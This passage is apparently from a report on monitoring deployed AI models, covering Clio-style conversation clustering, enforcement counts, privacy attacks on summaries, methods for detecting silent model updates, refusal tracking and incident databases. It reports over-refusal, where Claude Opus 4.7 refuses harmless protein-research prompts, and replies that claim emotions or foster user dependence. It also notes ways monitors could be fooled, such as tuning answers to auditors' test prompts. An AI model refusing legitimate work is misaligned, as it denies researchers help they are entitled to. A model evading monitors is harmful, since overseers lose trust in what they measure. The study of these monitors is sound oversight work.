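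Alarm counts are also a poor measure of prevalence. The classifier in this example flags about 0.1% of all conversations, which is a hundred times the true rate of harm. If its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 0.11%, perhaps because users took up a new hobby and it misclassified their conversations, the provider would see 10,000 extra alarms with no change in harm. The provider could measure prevalence better by grading a random sample of the alarms. About 49 of 5,000 alarms would be correct, which is enough for a rough estimate of the harm that the classifier can detect, though the amount it cannot detect would remain unknown.

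### How Clio groups conversations

A classifier looks for something its developers have already defined. To find unexpected problems, Anthropic built Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe as a way to study millions of conversations without having staff read them. It works in five steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out private details.
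2. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts them into groups, keeping each answer close to the average of its group.
3. Claude reads a sample of answers from each group and writes a title and a short summary.
4. The system drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any summary that it judges to contain private information.
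5. Claude arranges the groups, which can number in the thousands, into a hierarchy that analysts explore on a map.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% in the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

For safety work, Anthropic skips the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. In one case, Clio showed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation and banned them. Anthropic also ran Clio at two times when it had little idea what forms misuse might take: after the company first let Claude operate a computer, in October 2024, and before that year's US elections.

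Clio also helped Anthropic find faults in its classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where the classifiers disagreed with this rating. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, which are full of personal details, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of a group of role-playing conversations with sensitive themes. These results treat Claude's rating as correct, but some of the disagreements could be Claude's mistakes. The comparison also can't reveal problems that both Claude and the classifiers missed.

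Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is not suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse. What it finds also depends on the question analysts choose. In the invented blood thinner case, Clio would probably have grouped many of the 1,000 conversations about missed doses together, but a summary of what users wanted would not have shown that 4% of the answers were dangerous. To find those answers, analysts would have had to ask Claude whether the advice was correct, and Claude would have had to answer accurately.

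### Outside researchers and Anthropic Insights

Anthropic has since renamed Clio *Anthropic Insights*. In August 2026 it described a pilot in which three outside groups used the tool for their own studies, each of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The groups were a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They wrote the questions and received only the grouped results. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This matters for safety because a wrong answer does more damage in such work.

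The pilot also exposed a weakness in this kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however small, and the results will overstate how often things go wrong. The instructions for writing summaries make this worse because they slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Researchers who cannot read the conversations are unlikely to notice. Anthropic had them practise on WildChat, the public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and Anthropic removed one from the Oxford results for this reason.

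Some of the groups described breaches of Anthropic's rules, and Anthropic passed these results to its safety staff. It also shared most of them with the researchers, but edited or removed those that explained how users got around its safeguards. These covered between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study. The company therefore still decides what outsiders learn about misuse, although it told the researchers what it had changed and why.

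### Enforcement figures and misuse reports

Companies publish the results of their monitoring mainly as counts and case studies. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) gives the number of accounts it bans, and the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 versions of the page give earlier figures.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
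| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the latest period, but this doesn't show that harmful use rose. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of accounts or break down bans by reason, and a single operator who creates a million automated accounts could change the total more than all other offenders combined. Anthropic may also be counting more kinds of bans than before. The 2025 pages mention only breaches of the usage policy, while the current page includes breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries may use Claude.

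The rise in successful appeals, from about 3% to 11%, is more informative. It suggests that Anthropic either banned more people wrongly or became more willing to admit mistakes. The success rate is not the error rate for all bans, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, and people who run fake accounts probably appeal less often than people who have lost access to their work.

Reports of child sexual abuse material are more specific. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house that passes them to the police. About 84% came from hash matching. These reports mostly concern files that people uploaded, so they are little help in judging how Claude behaves. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the same months, more than eight times as many. The two counts can't be used to compare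 how dangerous Claude and ChatGPT are, because neither company relates its count to the amount of use. OpenAI also said in an earlier report that several reports can concern the same user or the same image.

The case studies describe what determined offenders do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. OpenAI publishes shorter reports on individual operations, such as *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). These reports help other companies recognise similar behaviour. They cannot show how common it is, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which it warns are not typical, and no company can report an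 operation it failed to notice.

Monitoring can also lead a provider to change its rules. Anthropic says it regularly updates its usage policy based on what it learns about how people use its models.

### Measuring risky replies instead of harm

Psychological harm is especially hard to monitor because the same affectionate reply may comfort one person and deepen another's dependence, and the damage may build up over months. A provider also cannot see most of the relevant facts about a user's life, such as whether they have friends or are unwell.

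*Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study by Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), therefore looks only at the model's replies. It defines eight behaviours that could plausibly contribute to harm. In four of them, the model claims to have consciousness, human experiences, a body or emotions. In the other four, it encourages attachment to itself, presents itself as a substitute for human relationships, promises to agree with the user whatever happens, or helps invade someone else's privacy. A provider can observe and change these behaviours, even though it cannot observe a user's state of mind. OpenAI's October 2025 mental-health figures, by contrast, concerned signs of distress among users.

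The team had language models produce and label about 47,000 replies, then compared several detectors. The cheapest used a simple statistical model for each behaviour. The most expensive asked a large language model to judge every reply three times and took the majority verdict. A *cascade* used the simple models to flag suspicious replies and the language model to confirm them. The table shows averages over the eight behaviours, measured on replies that a person had labelled. *Recall* is the share of real cases that a detector finds.

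| Detector | Precision | Recall | Fewer calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 76% | 74% | 100% |
| Language model | 80% | 78% | 0% |
| Cascade | 86% | 76% | 73% |

The cascade gave fewer false alarms than either method alone and lost little recall. It also makes fewer calls to the language model, especially when the behaviours are rare. On a sample of about 10,000 WildChat replies, it cut those calls by 97.1%.

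The 86% would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, as the base-rate example illustrates, because Akpinar and colleagues chose test replies to include plenty of positive cases. A single person labelled the replies, and every detector did poorly on claims of emotion. One WildChat result also looks wrong. The cascade should flag a reply only if the language model also flags it, yet the cascade flagged 1.5% of replies and the language model alone flagged 0.4%.

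The results over whole conversations are more useful for monitoring. The team ran the cascade on 705 conversations from a study of people whose chats with AI showed signs of delusion. After the model showed one of the behaviours, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show the same one in its next reply. This range excludes one behaviour because it was too rare. A provider could therefore watch for runs of risky replies and ignore isolated ones.

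These findings do not establish that the replies hurt anyone, because the team did not track how users fared. The team also warns providers not to treat a flag as evidence about a particular person. A fall in the number of flagged replies after an update would show that the model had changed. To learn whether users were better off, researchers would have to link these measurements to independent information about their health.

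### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and family quarrels, and few of them expect an analyst to study these conversations. Systems such as Clio try to protect users' privacy by giving staff summaries instead of the conversations themselves. Two studies have tested whether the summaries are as private as they appear.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio. They mixed artificial medical conversations with real ones from WildChat and played an attacker who knows a patient's age, sex and one symptom and can plant conversations in the data. With Claude models running the system, they identified the patient's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% by educated guessing. In a stricter version, the attacker made a claim only when a summary revealed a disease, and with Claude models every claim was correct. Across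 four families of models, 163 summaries revealed a disease, and Clio's automatic privacy check flagged none of them.

The attack became much harder as the data grew. With 100,000 conversations, an attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded for 2% of patients. Real studies also draw random samples from far more traffic. If a study sampled one conversation in 1,000, it would be unlikely to include a particular patient's conversation, and an attacker would have to plant about 50,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample.

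Anthropic relies on this argument. It considers the attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, partly because it reveals a study's dates only afterwards. It also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, but the team failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover attackers who plant conversations, and that criminals already send such services enormous numbers of messages. One of the three researchers works at Google, whose similar system the paper also criticises.

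The risk to any one user from a published study looks small because the company analyses only a sample of conversations and keeps the dates secret. The automatic check that should catch leaks failed completely in these tests, so a company that analysed all its traffic or announced its plans in advance would lose much of the protection.

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) studied a simpler danger by planting recognisable strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 artificial conversations and checking whether they appeared in the summaries. When the summaries quoted users, 50 of the 52 groups of conversations that contained such strings leaked at least one. After he removed groups with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an identifier, none did. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the deletion program was set up to recognise the format of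 the planted strings. The safeguards also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32, removing the small groups where rare harms are more likely to appear.

Deleting names and addresses does not protect users' privacy if someone has their full conversations. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in four countries and removed messages in which people described themselves. A language model could still usually infer a user's country and often their gender. It also made systematic errors, misclassifying half of the women as men, so a leaked profile can harm people even when it is false.

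Researchers and companies have proposed several protections:

- Larger groups make it harder to single anyone out. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum substantially.
- Akpinar and colleagues recommend analysing the model's replies and not the user's messages, testing detectors on artificial or public data so that staff need not read private conversations, and keeping results only as long as necessary.
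- *Differential privacy* adds random noise, so that including or leaving out one conversation can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of about *e*^ε. A smaller ε gives more protection. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a system of this kind with ε = 25, the share of correct claims fell from 100% to 48% with Claude models. The formal guarantee at that setting is almost meaningless, since *e*²⁵ is about 72 billion, and even so the summaries covered fewer topics.

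Differential privacy suits published statistics, but it cannot replace account reviews, which are meant to identify particular users. In those reviews, privacy depends on who has access, and outsiders have to trust what the company says about its controls. The spam network that Anthropic found with Clio is a good reason to let a few staff trace results to accounts, but a weaker reason to publish detailed summaries, because Anthropic could have banned those accounts without publishing anything.

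### What providers cannot see

Some customers' conversations are not available for later analysis. Even when Anthropic runs Clio for safety, it excludes trusted organisations with *zero-retention* agreements, under which it does not keep their data. Filters may still act on a request as it arrives, but if a hospital with such an agreement discovers a fault months later, the provider has no old conversations to search. Anthropic's 2026 pilot also left out all Team, Enterprise and API customers. Anthropic's public results describe people who use Claude's own products, and may be a poor guide to how people use a pharmacy's assistant.

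A provider can also create a gap in its monitoring by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use, that Anthropic had applied to the accounts of roughly 50,000 contractors. The setting turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the recording of flagged ones. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could later have a model read them. It could not have done this for a customer whose data it had deleted.

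Harm can be spread over several accounts or companies, with each part looking innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that offenders seldom keep to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. OpenAI's 2025 report of the same name describes an influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. Clio can connect accounts that send similar requests to Claude, but it has no access to the parts of an operation that use other companies' models, so companies have to share leads. For example, OpenAI began investigating a fraud ring in Cambodia after a tip from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

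Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, leave a larger gap. When someone runs such a model on their own computer, the developer doesn't receive the conversations, so it cannot estimate how common a problem is, ban a user or add a filter. It may never learn that a fault exists. If a provider's monitoring shows a drop in one type of misuse, the offenders may have moved to a downloaded model.

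Even with complete records, a provider sees only the conversation. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot follow what people do with an answer or reliably determine what they intended. A user who thanks the model for a recipe may later ignore it, cook it or fall ill from eating it. In the blood-thinner case, the provider's record would end when the patient closed the app, and the provider would learn of the hospital visit only if someone reported it.

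## Outside measurements of how deployed models change

Outsiders, who cannot read the conversations that providers use for monitoring, can find unannounced updates by sending the same prompts to a deployed system month after month and comparing the answers. Detecting a change now costs less than a dollar a year for many models. Finding out what changed costs thousands of times more, and outsiders can rarely find out why it changed.

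### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to the problem in July 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

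Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, replied that the tests treated changed behaviour as lost ability. Every number in the prime test was prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so both were mostly guessing. The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around its code, which the coding test counted as a failure even if the code was correct.

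Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their test, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, so the criticism explains only part of the drop. The formatting change would also have broken some customers' software, which ran GPT-4's code directly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that the two versions were openly different. Chen and colleagues' study therefore could not show whether a model changes while its name stays the same.

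### Tracking the probability of one token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These *log probabilities* can show changes that the answer doesn't. For example, a model may say "yes" both before and after an update, even though the probability of "yes" has fallen from 90% to 85%.

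Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities. They repeat this many times because these values fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model. Requests run on different machines, and other customers' requests in the same batch can slightly alter the arithmetic.

To compare two periods, they average each token's log probability in each period. If the averages for token *i* are *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, and *n* tokens appear in total, the difference between the periods is

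*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

They then check whether chance could produce a difference this large. They pool the readings from both periods, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate *S*. If very few random splits give an *S* as large as the original, the model has probably changed.

In a laboratory test on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models, the method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. It was less reliable at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly giving the model an algebra test.

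The team then tracked 189 endpoints from 10 companies every hour for more than four months in 2025. An *endpoint* is one model as served by one company. They flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and far outside the endpoint's recent range. An *S* of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule excludes small updates.

The paper reports 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, so a high count was likely, but these endpoints also had a higher rate of suspected changes than the others. The table groups the paper's results by company.

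| Company | Endpoints | Combined tracking time | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 years | 0 | 0 |
| xAI and Microsoft's Azure | 18 | 4.4 years | 3 | 0.7 |
| Seven companies serving open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 years | 34 | 1.1 |

Nearly all of the seven are hosts, companies that run models made by others. A host can change a model's behaviour while the published weights stay the same, for example by storing its copy of the weights at lower precision to save money. A developer that chooses an open-weight model for its stability therefore gets that stability only if it runs the model itself instead of using a host.

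The researchers could not confirm the changes. They had asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Some of the 37 changes may also matter little. Two appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same model, and another probably came from a superficial change in how the system turns tokens into text.

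OpenAI's systems may still have changed despite its zero. Its older API returns a *system fingerprint*, a label meant to identify the configuration behind an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 fingerprints (*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*). Each name, including those of dated snapshots, returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints.

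One snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, returned 129 different labels in spring 2026, although Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in it from June to December 2025. The periods differ, but the most likely explanation is that most of the configurations behind these labels give nearly the same answers. OpenAI's documentation told developers to treat a new label as a sign of an underlying change. Developers who followed that advice would have had constant false alarms. OpenAI now lists the feature as deprecated.

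### Detecting changes from answers alone

Log-probability tracking works only where a company returns the probabilities. The team found them on 23% of the endpoints it reached through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Companies can also make tracking more expensive by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter.

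*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that detects changes in a model from its answers alone. It relies on *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

These prompts are useful because of a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its top choice. If two tokens have scores *z*₁ and *z*₂ and the temperature is *T*, the ratio of their probabilities is e^((*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*). At a temperature of 1, a gap of 0.01 between the scores makes the first token only 1% more likely. At 0.001, the same gap makes it about 22,000 times as likely. At temperatures close to zero, a tied prompt produces both answers, but a tiny change to the model leaves only one. An ordinary prompt has a clear winner, so a small change to the model would not affect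 the answer.

The method has three steps:

1. Send a large number of very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature. Keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each answer appears.
3. At every later check, send the five prompts three times each and compare the answers with the record.

Exact ties should be extremely rare, but computers round the scores, and small hardware variations can change the result when scores are close. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

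Using several prompts reduces false alarms. If two answers to a prompt are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, but it will do this on all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000.

Hourly checks with B3IT would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. That is roughly 16 times the cost of tracking log probabilities, but a thirtieth of the cost of the next-best method that uses only the model's answers. On the cheaper models that the team monitored, hourly checks would average $0.52 per endpoint per year.

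In a trial of 53 endpoints over 23 days, B3IT detected eight lasting changes. The changelog of one host, Together AI, confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different Mistral model with 14 billion. This is good evidence that the method works, but Together AI had announced the change, so it was not a silent update. B3IT detects both announced and silent changes, so someone still has to check the changelog to tell which kind it found.

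### Refusals of Wikipedia pages

To find out how answers change, researchers have to ask meaningful questions and read the replies. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called AI Watchman. Every two weeks, the system asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics and counts the refusals. The articles are mostly neutral in tone, so a refusal probably reflects the subject.

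The system confirmed a change that OpenAI had announced. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1. The system also found changes that OpenAI had not announced. For example, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on a topic about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025.

That rise is weaker evidence of a change than it appears. Each topic has at most ten pages, so the rise represents no more than four additional refusals, and the system asks about each page only once per round. Suppose GPT-4.1 had a constant 40% chance of refusing each of ten pages. It would refuse two or fewer in one round and six or more in the next about 3% of the time. Among hundreds of topics, a few jumps of this size could occur by chance, although most topics have refusal rates far below 40%.

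The team did repeat its questions after refusals of pages about abortion also rose. It sent GPT-4.1 four pages 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. That page may be a borderline case, where the model's response is partly random. The repeats make the abortion finding more credible than the one about Israel.

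Neither finding reveals OpenAI's reasons. The rise on Israel coincided with news about ceasefire talks in Gaza, and the rise on abortion with a Texas bill on abortion pills. Dai and colleagues mention political pressure as a possibility but say they lack the evidence to establish it. GPT-5 and OpenAI's separate moderation filter did not become stricter about Israel, which is hard to reconcile with a company-wide policy. GPT-4.1's own explanations help little because about 70% of its refusals cited the length of the page, but it repeated hundreds of longer pages.

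Counting refusals can also miss how a model has changed. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat a page about Taiwan. By April it was answering, but it replaced the text with a statement that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". A monitor that counted only refusals would have recorded this as greater openness.

Cost also limits this kind of monitoring. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly checks of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year. Asking each question 100 times, as they did for the abortion pages, would cost 100 times as much. It would make sense to run B3IT or log-probability tracking all the time and pay for the detailed questions only after an alarm.

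### More refusals and greater safety

A stricter model is not necessarily safer. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared how models respond to 141 prompts about protein research. Each group of three prompts describes similar tasks but involves proteins of increasing risk, from ordinary human proteins to toxins and dangerous pathogens.

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Going by the majority of five attempts at each prompt, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Of the new refusals, 21 concerned the harmless proteins. The refusal rate for that group rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, while the rate for the most dangerous group stayed at 100%.

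Weidener and colleagues conclude that Anthropic made the model less useful to researchers without making it better at catching harmful requests. The loss of usefulness is well supported for these prompts, but the evidence that safety did not improve is weaker because Opus 4.6 already refused every prompt in the most dangerous group, leaving no room for improvement. Opus 4.7 might resist disguised requests or repeated attempts better, but this test would not have detected that.

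The comparison also covers everything between the customer and the model, as well as the model itself. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals gave the same kind of reason, which suggests a filter with a few standard messages, but the researchers could not separate the effects of any filter from those of the model's weights. All three versions were named releases that customers could choose between, so the result shows how much can change between releases, not how much a silent update can change.

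*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) found changes in the opposite direction when it compared two generations of four model families on 726 hostile prompts. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often and gave harmful answers more often, while Mistral's newer Pixtral model gave fewer harmful answers. Different people rated the two generations, which may account for part of the difference. A test of whether an update made a model safer needs both harmful requests that the old version sometimes answered and legitimate requests that it sometimes refused.

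### A replaced audio model

An update can also disrupt a product that relied on the old model. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can recognise children by their voices. During the study, in May 2026, OpenAI replaced one of the models, GPT-4o Audio Preview, with gpt-audio. The team played the new model recordings of 28 children aged 5 to 10 and asked 924 times whether the speaker was over 13, and 924 times whether the speaker was over 18. The model refused every time.

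A company that used such a test to protect children would have had to decide how to treat a speaker after a refusal, and its results on these recordings would have depended on that rule rather than on the child's voice. Its product would have made no errors if it treated the speaker as a child, and would have got every child wrong if it treated the speaker as an adult.

The old model had hardly worked on these recordings either. On one set of clips that the team played to both models, it refused 94% of the questions about whether the speaker was over 13 and 96.4% of those about whether the speaker was over 18. It answered nearly all questions about a different set of recordings, from 250 older children, so a developer who tested it on similar voices could have concluded that it worked. The new model has a different name, so this was a replacement rather than a change to a model that kept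 its name.

Stewart and colleagues also could not rule out a technical fault. When they asked gpt-audio for an age, it sometimes responded with a request for the recording they had just sent, so the sound may never have reached the model.

They had reason to be cautious, because they had already traced another strange result to their own software. Google's Gemini had estimated the children's average age at 36.8, when it was actually 7.4, because an old version of the program that sends recordings to Gemini had garbled them. With a newer version of the program, Gemini's estimate for one seven-year-old fell from 48 to 7. Anyone who compared only the results could have concluded that Google had greatly improved the model.

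### The Silent Updates Scorecard

These studies test whether deployed systems change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examines whether providers publish enough for anyone to follow the changes. It defines a silent update a little more narrowly than usual, as an undisclosed change that materially affects what users see.

Two researchers assessed nine providers on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, retirement of old models, safety documents and outside testing. One scored the providers using public documents and ordinary API access, and the other checked whether the evidence justified each score. The average was 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, though Meta's API was not fully open during the study.

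| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Put a version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keep a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Document a snapshot that customers can keep using | 5 of 9 |
| List the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| Point out safety-related changes in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Name the exact snapshot used in safety tests | 1 of 9 |
| State which snapshot runs the chat app | 0 of 7 |
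| Let outsiders verify that the system in use is the one tested | 0 of 9 |

The *disclosure gap* lies between the upper and lower rows. Providers publish many safety results, but outsiders cannot connect them to the system that customers use. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but readers cannot tell from the card whether the results came from that snapshot.

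The last row depends on a demanding standard. In their scoring guide, Abraham and Bucknall ask only whether an outsider can match a model to its safety tests using public information. Anthropic has a reasonable claim to meet that standard, because its model names are fixed and its card for Opus 4.7 states that the company tested the final released snapshot. But in the main text, they want proof that the weights, system prompt and filters are all identical to those tested. No provider offers that, though the host Replicate comes close for the models it runs. It labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so any change produces a new code.

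They also scored seven hosts on four questions. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model. The same model can also have different filters or retirement dates on different services. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's service listed it until September.

The scorecard measures what providers disclose and cannot show how many silent updates they make, so a provider with a low score may rarely change its models. The paper proposes more direct measures, such as the share of deployed versions with no changelog entry, but calculating them would require continuous monitoring. A natural next step would be to combine the scorecard with B3IT and count how many of the detected changes appear in a changelog.

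### Proposed rules for disclosure

Because the EU Code and California's law leave companies to judge which changes call for new documents, Abraham and Bucknall propose three more precise triggers:

- **Capability.** If a change moves test scores or refusal rates past a set threshold, or gives the model a new dangerous ability, the provider repeats its full safety evaluation.
- **Drift.** If answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount, the provider updates its documentation, even if it did not intend any change.
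- **Component.** If the provider alters a system prompt, filter, search tool, routing rule or similar part, it records the change publicly within a fixed period.

The component trigger would fill a clear gap, because current rules focus on the weights and providers often change other components. Setting the thresholds is harder. Abraham and Bucknall offer the numbers only as illustrations, and accept that a provider could keep its model's answers stable on the chosen prompts while its answers to other prompts drift. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or keeping some secret.

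They also want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. Six of the nine providers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be used against it. Cohere, which did well on the scorecard, bans benchmarking outright. Without this protection, a provider could publish its changes and still stop others from checking them.

### Should providers disclose every change?

Providers have practical reasons for making some changes without notice. Ristea and Mavroudis list routine maintenance, safety improvements, managing computing capacity and gradual releases, and see no need to assume deception. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object that new rules would add costs, expose them more to audits and reduce their flexibility.

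The need to act quickly is a good reason not to require advance notice of changes. If people discover a way to get weapons instructions from a model, the provider should block it within hours, without waiting for a consultation or a full set of tests. But the provider should still disclose the change later. Under the component trigger, it could add a filter first and record it afterwards. The capability trigger is more of a problem, because a provider that had to repeat its whole evaluation after tightening a filter might put off the fix. An exemption for urgent repairs, with testing to follow, would remove that reason to delay.

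Providers can also argue, as Anthropic did about its security incidents, that disclosure helps attackers. This is a strong reason to withhold the details of a filter, which could show attackers how to avoid it, but a much weaker reason to withhold the date it changed. Attackers can already detect many changes for a few dollars a year, so keeping the date secret mainly leaves honest customers uninformed. With a one-line notice, the pharmacy chain could rerun its questions about missed doses the same day.

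The objection about routine maintenance is the hardest to answer. If one snapshot can run on more than a hundred configurations in two months, a public record of every adjustment would make the important entries hard to find. It would make more sense to record every change to weights, system prompts and filters, and to report changes in hardware or routing only when they noticeably alter the answers. The proposed component trigger is broader, since it also covers routing and the amount of computation a model may use.

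A provider cannot disclose changes it has not noticed, even if rules require disclosure. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company detected them. At the worst point, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Regular testing by the provider or by outsiders might have caught the problem sooner.

Ristea and Mavroudis discuss an alternative called *attestation*. The provider would run the model on secure hardware that signs each answer with proof of the exact configuration behind it. An auditor could then confirm that the system had not changed, without seeing the weights. Attestation would also work against a provider that recognised the auditors' test prompts and tuned its answers to them, a tactic that could defeat B3IT. But it requires the provider's cooperation and equipment that companies have not yet built at the necessary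 scale. It would detect harmless changes as well as serious ones, so regulators would still need to decide which changes require new safety tests.

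## Incident reports and incident databases

Researchers and regulators use incident records to learn whether a deployed system has hurt anyone, since repeated tests can show that the system has changed but not whether it caused harm. Public databases collect cases largely from the news. Where the law requires it, companies also report incidents to a government body, and those reports usually stay confidential.

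### From news story to database entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone. It covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so an entry does not establish that the system was at fault. Editors group news reports about the same event into a single incident. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*).

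Suppose a local newspaper writes about the patient in the invented case who followed the bad advice on blood thinners and went to hospital. A reader submits the story, an editor opens an incident, and later stories about the same patient are added to it. Someone may then classify the incident. A scheme from MIT records whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, and whether it happened before or after release. It also assigns the case to one of 24 areas of risk. A scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm. Another scheme records the technical cause of the failure and marks that cause as "known" or "potential".

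Two careful people could classify this case differently, one as false information and the other as a system failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AIID allows for such disagreement and hosts several classification schemes, but has not applied any of them to the whole collection. Abraham and colleagues had a language model classify every incident for their own study, which fills the gaps but adds the model's mistakes to those of the editors.

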